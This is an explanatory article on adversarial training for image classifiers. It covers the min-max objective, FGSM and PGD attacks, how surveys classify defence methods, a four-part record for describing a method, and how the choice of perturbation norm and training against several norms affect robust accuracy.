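# Adversarial training methods classified by crafting strategy, threat model, and targeted or non-targeted attack

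## What adversarial training does

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. The developer alters training inputs so that the model gets them wrong, trains the model to get them right, and repeats both steps throughout training. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers have also applied the method to malware detectors, speech synthesis and language models.

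NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. It lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proven resilient.

Adversarial training methods differ in which attacks the model should withstand (the threat model), how the developer makes the altered inputs (the crafting strategy), and whether the attack is meant to cause one chosen wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (a non-targeted attack). Nearly all of them share one objective and one training loop, both based on a few ideas from ordinary training.

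### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and produces a raw score for every class it knows. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A toy classifier with three classes, panda, gibbon and ostrich, might give a photograph of a panda the logits 4, 2 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how wrong the model is, equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which here is −ln 0.867, or about 0.14. If the panda and gibbon logits were swapped, the correct class would have a probability of only 11.7% and the loss would rise to about 2.14.

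Training keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the model's weights so that the loss falls. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each weight rose a little. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing it, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input pixels, written $\nabla_x \text{loss}$. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss and make the model more wrong. The simplest kind of attack changes the image in this way while keeping the weights fixed.

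### A panda that becomes a gibbon

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, kept only the signs, and shifted each pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss. This shift corresponds to the last bit of an 8-bit image. The two photographs look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labelled the altered one "gibbon".

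Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how such small changes can have such a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 (a made-up but modest figure), shifting each input by 0.007 moves the score by about 10.5. In the toy classifier above, a gap of 2 was enough to separate panda from gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks aren't linear, but they argue that these networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

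The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Random noise shifts some pixels in directions that increase the model's error and others in directions that reduce it, so the effects mostly cancel. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet about half were still classified correctly. Crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

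An attack needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Researchers call this limit the budget and write it $\epsilon$. They measure a change $\delta$ against it with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change to any single number in the list. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image, so a change of 0.01 to every number has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.55. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

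The problem becomes meaningless if the perturbation budget is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into the same flat grey, which no classifier can trace back to the original.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues changed one thing, and let an adversary alter each input before the model sees it:

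$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples, in practice those in the training set. The perturbation $\delta$ is added to the input, and the condition $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ keeps it within the budget. Implementations usually also require $x+\delta$ to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

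The formula's inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches, for each image, for the allowed change that raises the loss most. This is the problem of attacking the model. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that even these worst cases have a low loss. If the budget is zero, no change is allowed and the formula reduces to ordinary training, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains.

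Training on random changes within the budget would take much less computation than searching for the maximum in the formula. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, their network got 89.4% of adversarial examples wrong. Training with random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on examples crafted from the gradient cut it to 17.9%. The search is therefore worth the extra computation, at least against the attack used in training.

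For very simple models the inner maximisation has an exact answer. Logistic regression separates two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, by the sign of a score $w \cdot x + b$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the most damaging change shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the correct answer, which lowers $y(w \cdot x + b)$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. The worst-case loss is therefore

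$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

and the search disappears from the training problem altogether. The damage can be severe even here: a logistic regression that told threes from sevens with 1.6% error went to 99% error under this change, with a budget of 0.25.

Deep networks have no such formula, so developers use the gradient to search for the worst change, either in one large step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or in many small ones (projected gradient descent, PGD). They cannot be sure that the search has found it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed something. The objective is low worst-case loss, which would make the model resist every allowed change, but a developer only gets low loss on the changes that one particular search found.

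The outer half is also difficult because the worst change depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that a developer can freeze $\delta$ and take an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem says that, for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the exact maximiser can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, because they have kinks and the search for the worst change is only approximate. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily through training. They also found that small networks lacked the capacity for this training. Some that learned to classify ordinary digits well gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD.

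### One training batch, step by step

Models learn from small groups of examples called batches. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reduces the many published methods to one loop, which runs as follows for a single panda photograph in a batch.

1. Choose a starting change. This can be zero or a random point within the budget.
2. Choose the attack label, the label that the search will use. A non-targeted attack normally uses the true label, "panda", and raises the loss on it. A targeted attack uses a chosen wrong label, say "gibbon", and lowers the loss on that.
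3. Craft the example. With the weights frozen, the attack adjusts the change and keeps it within the budget. Adding the final change to the photograph gives the adversarial example.
4. Choose the training label, the answer that the model should learn to give. This is normally "panda".
5. Update the weights. The developer computes the loss of the altered photograph against the training label and moves the weights to reduce it.

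The next batch then needs fresh examples, because the weights have changed and the old weak spots may have moved.

The attack label and the training label are separate choices, though this is easy to miss in a non-targeted attack, where both are usually "panda". Suppose a targeted attack has pushed the toy classifier's logits to 2 for panda and 4 for gibbon. If the training label is "panda", the loss is 2.14, and the update moves the model back towards the right answer. If it is "gibbon", the loss is only 0.14, and the update makes the model more confident in the attacker's answer. Reusing the attack label for the weight update would therefore teach the model the mistake that training was supposed to remove. When a paper describes its training examples as targeted, the term covers how the attack made them, but not which label the model learned from. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images,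 Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, presents the targeted and non-targeted versions of the one-step attack together, and they differ only in the label and in a plus or minus sign.

Implementations of this loop vary. Some developers soften the training label, so that the model aims for, say, 90% panda instead of 100%. A developer can also craft examples on one network and train another, so Zhao and colleagues give the attacked model and the trained model separate symbols. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the original and altered images equally in the loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images.

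Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps to craft each adversarial example and one more gradient computation to update the weights, so each batch took about eight gradient computations instead of one.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A model trained this way needs two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

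Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the budget of 8, the same network scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. Since a better search can only find more failures, a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and figures from different attacks are not comparable. Partly for this reason, researchers have settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it the evaluation that researchers widely consider most reliable.

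Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. The network design that reached 87.3% clean accuracy with adversarial training in the 2017 experiments reached 95.2% with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared more recent robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, and a substantial gap remained. Its robust CIFAR-10 models had clean accuracies between 82% and 94% and robust accuracies between 27% and 64%, under AutoAttack with the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8. It is less clear how large the loss has to be, since the training method in *Robust Alignment* (2026) improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with standard training on PGD examples.

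### Poisoning and generative adversarial networks

Adversarial training can be confused with poisoning because both can involve training on altered examples. Poisoning is an attack in which someone who controls part of the training data inserts or alters examples so that the finished model misbehaves. In adversarial training, the developer adds altered examples with their correct labels to defend the model against what NIST calls evasion attacks. These attacks happen when the model is already in use and the attacker can alter only its inputs.

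Adversarial training aims to produce a classifier that makes fewer mistakes under attack. It differs from a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other, usually to get a good image generator. One network produces artificial images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Adversarial training in its common form has no second network, only a search that uses the classifier's own gradients. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Ian Goodfellow was first author of the papers that introduced generative adversarial networks and the fast gradient sign method in the same year.

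### Where the method came from

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. NIST traces adversarial examples for the linear models in spam filters to 2004. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. Their attack was targeted, meaning it searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier give it a chosen wrong label. In one set of pictures, the classifier labeled every altered image "ostrich".

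They also trained a small network on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its error on ordinary MNIST digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone (a standard penalty on large weights). The aim at that stage was to perform better on normal data, and performance improved only when they also altered the signals inside the network, layer by layer. Each example required a slow optimisation, which kept the experiments small.

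Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2014 with an attack that needs only one gradient computation, making it fast enough to run on every batch. They too saw ordinary MNIST error fall, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so the loss of clean accuracy that later work found on CIFAR-10 does not always occur. Their network was still quite vulnerable, and when an adversarial example fooled it, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

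In 2017, Mądry and colleagues presented the min-max formula and trained networks against PGD. Their MNIST network reached 89.3% robust accuracy against their strongest attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and they invited other researchers to break their networks. They called their CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

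## How surveys classify the methods, and a four-part record for any method

Most adversarial training methods since 2017 modify the PGD training that Mądry and colleagues introduced. They change the loss, the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps, the data or the network, and often several of these at once. Surveys group these methods quite differently, mainly because the surveys address different questions.

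### Four classifications

The question for Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, was which idea lies behind each change. They knew of no earlier survey devoted to adversarial training, and they sorted the methods into seven groups:

- Regularisation methods add a term to the loss. One of them, TRADES, penalises the model when its outputs for a clean image and for the altered version differ.
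- Curriculum methods start with weak attacks and strengthen them as the model improves.
- Ensemble methods craft examples on several networks instead of one.
- Adaptive-budget methods give each image its own ε, because some images lie closer than others to the boundary between two classes.
- Semi-supervised and unsupervised methods add images without labels, since robust training needs much more data than ordinary training.
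- Efficient methods cut the computing time. Bai and colleagues report that conventional methods such as PGD training take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.
- The last group holds everything else, such as smoother activation functions and examples made by interpolation.

Some of these names describe a purpose, such as "efficient", and others a technique, such as "ensemble", so a fast method that uses several networks would belong in both groups.

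*Adversarial Training Methods for Deep Learning*, a systematic review published in the journal *Algorithms* in 2022, groups methods by the attack that crafts the training examples. It has headings for FGSM, for PGD and the closely related basic iterative method, for several older attacks, and for generative models that produce the examples. This grouping is easier to apply than one based on ideas, because a paper normally names its attack. The drawback is that most methods fall under the FGSM and PGD headings, because research has concentrated on those two attacks, as the review concludes. The reviewers had to subdivide the PGD heading, and the subdivisions include curriculum, adaptive, efficient, regularisation and semi-supervised methods, which are five of Bai and colleagues' seven groups.

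Zhao and colleagues classify methods by which part of the training set-up they change. The data group covers extra images and the attacks themselves. Network design covers architectures, components such as activation functions, and training with several models. Training configuration covers the loss, the labels, the weight updates and the learning rate. A single method can change two of these parts. For example, one fast method starts each attack from a perturbation left over from earlier training and adds a term to the loss. Zhao and colleagues describe its starting point under data and its loss term under training configuration.

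Silva and Najafirad (2020) give the widest of the four classifications in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*. They first separate robust optimisation from gradient masking, a defence that leaves the attacker with useless gradients, and from the detection of adversarial examples. They then divide robust optimisation into adversarial training, certified defences and regularisation.

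The first two handle the inner maximisation differently. Adversarial training runs an attack, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the search reaches a loss of 2.14, the true maximum is at least 2.14. Certified defences compute an upper bound. If the correct class still scores highest under that bound, no attack within the stated threat model can succeed.

Regularisation is harder to separate from the other two because many regularisation methods also craft adversarial examples. These methods change the training objective so that small changes to the input have less effect on the output. Silva and Najafirad place TRADES under regularisation and adversarial logit pairing under adversarial training, although both penalise differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered images. Bai and colleagues put both under regularisation.

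### Surveys since 2023

*A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (2023), a later survey published in Chinese, follows the min-max formula closely by separating the generation of adversarial examples (the inner half) from the defensive training of the model (the outer half). Most of the other later surveys take a wider view. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), for example, sorts defences by five stages in a system's life: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference.

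The surveys of 2025 and 2026 broadened the coverage of tasks, evidence and history. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) covers object detection as well as image classification, and lists the attacks each defence mitigates and the datasets on which it has been shown to work. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) groups most later work on adversarial training under two aims, better robustness on new data and more efficient training. Tekeste et al. survey twenty years of attacks and defences in *AML* (2026), map classes of vulnerability to the machine-learning lifecycle, and object to dating the field from 2014.

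These surveys help a reader find the right kind of defence, but they are less useful for comparing two adversarial training methods, because both may have the same stage, task and aim.

### Why one method lands in several groups

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues published in 2018, crafts training examples on networks other than the one being trained. Bai and colleagues give it its own group, while Silva and Najafirad put it under adversarial training, next to FGSM and PGD training. Zhao and colleagues list it under network design, as a technique that uses several models. The review of automated driving describes it as adding perturbations from other models to the training data, a description that would fit Zhao and colleagues' data group just as well.

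Part of the trouble is that sources use the word "ensemble" for different things. The example that Zhao and colleagues cite under that name is a different method, in which several networks train together and share what they learn from adversarial examples. The 2022 review has separate headings for ensemble models and "method-based ensemble adversarial training". *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which presents a new attack, uses "ensemble" to mean several robust models combined into one classifier. It lists ensembles and adversarial training as two of four classes of training-time defence, but describes all four as relying on adversarial training.

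The categories are not mutually exclusive, so better vocabulary would not remove the overlap. Each method has an idea behind it, an attack that crafts its examples and a part of the set-up that it changes, so it has a place in each of these classifications. For example, MART gives extra weight to images that the model gets wrong, and MMA tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. Bai and colleagues file MART under regularisation and MMA under adaptive budgets. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) groups them together because both treat correctly classified images differently from misclassified ones. Both groupings are accurate, but neither gives enough detail to rebuild the method.

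One remedy is to let a method belong to more than one category. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences for language-model prompts, gives each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. The same approach works for adversarial training if every method gets an entry for each main choice.

### The record

The record has three lines for the attack used in training and a fourth for what the model learns from it.

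| Line | What to enter | Where a paper usually gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Norm, budget, attacker's knowledge | The condition under the "max" in the objective; the experimental settings |
| Crafting | Loss climbed, number of steps, starting point, source model | The attack's update rule or the algorithm listing |
| Target rule | None, random, least likely, nearest or all | The label inside the attack's loss |
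| Training label and loss | The answer the model should learn, the loss, any clean images in the mix | The outer minimisation; the line that updates the weights |

The source model is the network whose gradients or outputs guide the attack. PGD training uses the network being trained, while ensemble adversarial training uses a set of other networks. The source model entry therefore captures the main idea of ensemble adversarial training, whichever group a survey puts the method in.

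The target rule is how a targeted attack picks its wrong label. In the toy classifier, a photograph of a panda had probabilities of 86.7% for panda, 11.7% for gibbon and 1.6% for ostrich. The nearest target, defined here as the most probable wrong class, is gibbon, and the least likely is ostrich. A random rule could pick either, and "all" means attacking towards both. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that makes nine attacks per image. The entry for a non-targeted attack is "none".

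The fourth line is necessary because the first three describe how the altered image comes about and stop before the weights change. TRADES shows how much can depend on that last step. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, its training loss is

$$\text{loss}(x, y) + \beta \cdot \text{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they agree. The number β sets how much weight that difference gets.

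Suppose an attack swaps the toy classifier's panda and gibbon logits. The loss in PGD training is the cross-entropy on the altered photograph, 2.14. TRADES adds the cross-entropy on the clean photograph, 0.14, to β times a divergence of about 1.5, so its loss is about 1.64 when β is 1. The two methods therefore update the weights differently, even with the same altered photograph.

The TRADES penalty pulls the two outputs together even when the model misclassifies the clean image. MART weights a similar penalty by one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean image. For the clean panda above, that weight is about 0.13. If the model gave "panda" only 11.7% on the clean photograph, the weight would be about 0.88.

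### Filling in the record for PGD training

Most entries for PGD training come from two formulas. The first is the min-max objective, which gives the norm and the budget and shows that the model learns the correct label $y$. The second is the attack's update rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \text{Proj}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}\, \text{loss}(x^t, y;\, \theta)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, α is the step size, and Proj brings the result back within the budget. The loss uses the true label, and the plus sign means that the attack raises that loss, so the target rule is "none". A minus sign with a chosen wrong label, usually written $y'$ or $y_{target}$, would indicate a targeted attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the same weights θ, so the source model is the network in training. The attack uses that network's gradient, which means the attacker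 has full knowledge of the model (a white-box setting). The formula doesn't give the number of steps or the starting point, so a reader has to look for them in the description of the experiments.

A "max" can also appear inside the loss. Bai and colleagues write TRADES with the "max" in front of the term that compares the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed images. The attack therefore searches for the image whose output differs most from the clean image's output, without using the true label. The "loss climbed" entry for TRADES is this comparison term.

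Surveys are a risky source for individual entries. Silva and Najafirad list the CIFAR-10 result of Mądry and colleagues as a 54.2% error under an $\ell_2$ budget of 8. Bai and colleagues list what must be the same result, 45.80% accuracy, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which agrees with the original experiments. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image a straight-line distance of up to about 1.74, whereas an $\ell_2$ budget of 8 on the same brightness scale allows only 0.031, about 55 times less.

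The attack listed in a results table may also differ from the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained with a seven-step attack but got the 45.8% figure by testing with a twenty-step one. Silva and Najafirad's results table lists "Step-LL", a single step towards the least likely class, beside ensemble adversarial training. Step-LL is the attack used to measure the reported error rate, so its listing doesn't show that the method trained on least-likely targets.

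### Filling in the record for a method with targets

Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 training on targeted examples makes a useful contrast. Silva and Najafirad write the attack as

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y')$$

with every pixel of $x+\delta$ between 0 and 1. The label $y'$ is the chosen wrong answer, and $c$ sets how much the size of the change counts.

| Entry | PGD training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | Training on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues |
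|---|---|---|
| Norm | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
| Budget | 8/255 | No fixed limit; the search looks for a small change |
| Knowledge | Full | Full |
| Loss | Raises cross-entropy on the true label | Lowers the loss on the target label, plus a penalty on size |
| Steps | 7 gradient steps | Repeated steps of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser |
| Starting point | Random point within the budget | Open in the formula |
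| Source model | The network in training | The network in training |
| Target rule | None | A chosen wrong label; the formula doesn't give the rule |
| Training label and loss | True label; cross-entropy on altered images only | True label; a mix of clean and altered images |

The budget entries follow Silva and Najafirad's distinction between two kinds of perturbation. PGD training sets a limit on the size of the change, while in the 2013 attack the size is one of the quantities the search minimises, so some images may receive much larger changes than others. A robust accuracy "at ε = 8/255" therefore refers to a limit that Mądry and colleagues used in training, but the 2013 training had no equivalent limit.

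The target entry is incomplete because the formula takes $y'$ as given. To repeat the training, a reader would also need to know whether the targets were random, nearest or something else. The gap is worth recording because two methods whose examples are both described as "targeted" may use different rules for choosing targets.

### Entries that change, and choices with no entry

The record for some methods needs a rule instead of a single value, because their attack settings vary between images or change during training. Instance adaptive adversarial training gives each image the largest ε for which all images within that distance still belong to the same class. Curriculum adversarial training raises the number of PGD steps once the model reaches high accuracy against the current attack. Zhao and colleagues describe a hybrid that starts with FGSM and later moves to stronger attacks such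 as PGD.

The record omits other choices, such as the network's architecture, and some have large effects. Zhao and colleagues compare ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. Both were trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with one attack step per image and 100 passes through the data. Their robust accuracies were close under $\ell_\infty$ attack, at 35.5% for ResNet-50 and 36.6% for ViT-S, but under $\ell_2$ attack ResNet-50 scored 18.2% and ViT-S 41.4%.

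The record also leaves out the amount of training data, the learning rate and when training stops. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that many proposed improvements are less effective than claimed, and that basic settings such as the training schedule and early stopping seem to account for much of the gain. When two methods have different records and different scores, a reader can credit the difference in scores to the attack only if these settings match.

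## Choosing the threat model

A developer has to choose the threat model before crafting any training examples, because the search for the worst change covers only the changes the attacker may make. The choice also determines what the final robust accuracy measures. A network that classifies half its images correctly under one perturbation budget can fail on almost all of them under another that looks just as small.

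### Goal, capability and knowledge

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens.

An attacker may want to stop a system from serving its users, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information about the model or its training data. Adversarial training defends only against attacks that cause wrong outputs by altering the inputs to a trained model, whether those attacks are targeted or non-targeted.

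The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, limited or full control over training labels, and the ability to send queries. The attacks in adversarial training need control of the test data. That category is too coarse for a training objective because it includes both shifting every pixel by one brightness step and putting stickers on a road sign, so researchers add a budget that limits how the attacker can change the input.

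An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box (full knowledge) to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to query it. Gray-box covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testing against them shows how a defence holds up in the worst case.

Real attacks can differ greatly from the usual research setting. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. Masking can change a pixel by far more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows.

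Other kinds of data need other limits. An altered malware file still has to run, and an altered sentence has to keep its meaning. Two groups working on network security found that attacks designed for images produced infeasible examples in that field.

### What each norm allows

Besides the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest single change) and the $\ell_2$ norm (straight-line distance), researchers also use the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes:

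$$\|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

An $\ell_1$ budget allows a few large changes or many tiny ones. On CIFAR-10, a common $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, and some experiments use 12 for $\ell_1$. The table compares these budgets with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 by measuring five changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

| Change | $\ell_\infty$ size | $\ell_2$ size | $\ell_1$ size |
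|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, all on one value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, spread evenly | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| $\ell_1$ budget of 12, on twelve values | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| $\ell_1$ budget of 12, spread evenly | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 |

None of the sets of changes permitted by the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets contains another. A change that just fits the $\ell_\infty$ budget can have an $\ell_2$ norm more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. A change that uses the whole $\ell_2$ budget on one pixel value moves it by 0.5, which is half the distance from black to white and about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

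Perturbation budgets within one norm are nested, so if no change of up to 8/255 can fool a model on some image, no change of up to 4/255 can either. This guarantee does not extend to other norms, so protection against changes measured in those norms has to be tested.

The norm also affects how the attack moves. Each step of PGD goes in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step size, and this direction depends on how the attacker measures size. Take an image with three values, a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and a step of size 0.1:

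- Under $\ell_\infty$ the best step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which uses only the signs.
- Under $\ell_2$ it is about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016), which follows the gradient itself.
- Under $\ell_1$ it is (0.1, 0, 0), with everything on the most sensitive value.

Attacks that use the $\ell_1$ step are slow because it changes one value at a time. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) replaced it with a step that changes every value whose gradient is above a chosen percentile, which made $\ell_1$ attacks fast enough to use in adversarial training.

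### Why protection in one norm can fail in another

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks, each against a single norm, and attacked them in all three, with budgets of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network kept 57.3% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks, only about four points below the $\ell_2$-trained network, but 16.0% under $\ell_1$ attacks. Some protection therefore carries over, but a developer could hardly have predicted how much from the budgets alone.

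Tramèr and Boneh use an artificial two-class problem to give a reason to expect such failures. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) most of the time, and many weak features, each weakly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 300 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time.

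An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount, which moves the sum by 600 and reverses the answer, but it can barely change the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the $\ell_\infty$ attacker and always loses to the $\ell_1$ attacker, and the reverse holds for a classifier that relies on the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing the features doesn't help, since every classifier for this problem has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, no better than giving the same answer every time.

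They prove a similar conflict, in a slightly weaker form, between $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts of the image. The theorem shows that "robust feature" has no meaning until someone states the threat model. It doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for real photographs, which are much more complicated than the data it assumes.

### Training on several norms at once

The natural response is to let the attacker choose among the norms. If $\Delta_\infty$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_1$ are the three sets of permitted changes, the inner maximisation becomes

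$$\max_{\delta \,\in\, \Delta_\infty \cup\, \Delta_2 \,\cup\, \Delta_1} \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against several norms at once. Both run a separate attack for each norm. The "max" method trains only on the example with the highest loss, and the "avg" method trains on all of them. If the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks raise the loss on a panda photograph to 0.9, 2.1 and 0.4, "max" updates the weights using the $\ell_2$ example alone, while "avg" uses the mean loss of about 1.13. In both methods, the computation needed to craft examples grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

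Maini and colleagues objected that each attack works in isolation and can't use the room that the other norms offer. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), makes the choice at every step. From the current change $\delta^{(t)}$ it takes one step per norm and brings each result back within that norm's budget:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \text{Proj}_p\left(\delta^{(t)} + v_p\right), \qquad p \in \{\infty, 2, 1\}$$

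Here $v_p$ is the steepest step for norm $p$, as in the three-value example above. The attack keeps whichever of the three candidates has the highest loss and starts the next step from there. All three use the same gradient, so the extra work per step is mainly computing their losses.

The CIFAR-10 results below come from the first 1,000 test images, with ten random restarts for most attacks. Some of the attacks use no gradients. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

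| Trained with | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

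MSD had three times the worst-case accuracy of $\ell_\infty$ training and was only 2.7 points less accurate against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Unlike the other networks, the $\ell_1$-trained network did poorly in its own norm, with 7.9% accuracy. It did reasonably well against the $\ell_1$ version of PGD but failed against attacks that use only the predicted label, which suggests gradient masking.

The ranking of "max" and "avg" is unstable. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues found that "max" reached 42.1%, "avg" 34.9%, and MSD 58.4%. Tuning mattered a lot there too. Only a tenth of the "max" settings they tried gave more than 40% accuracy, whereas about 40% of the MSD runs passed 50%. MSD's advantage may therefore come as much from being easy to train as from its stronger attack.

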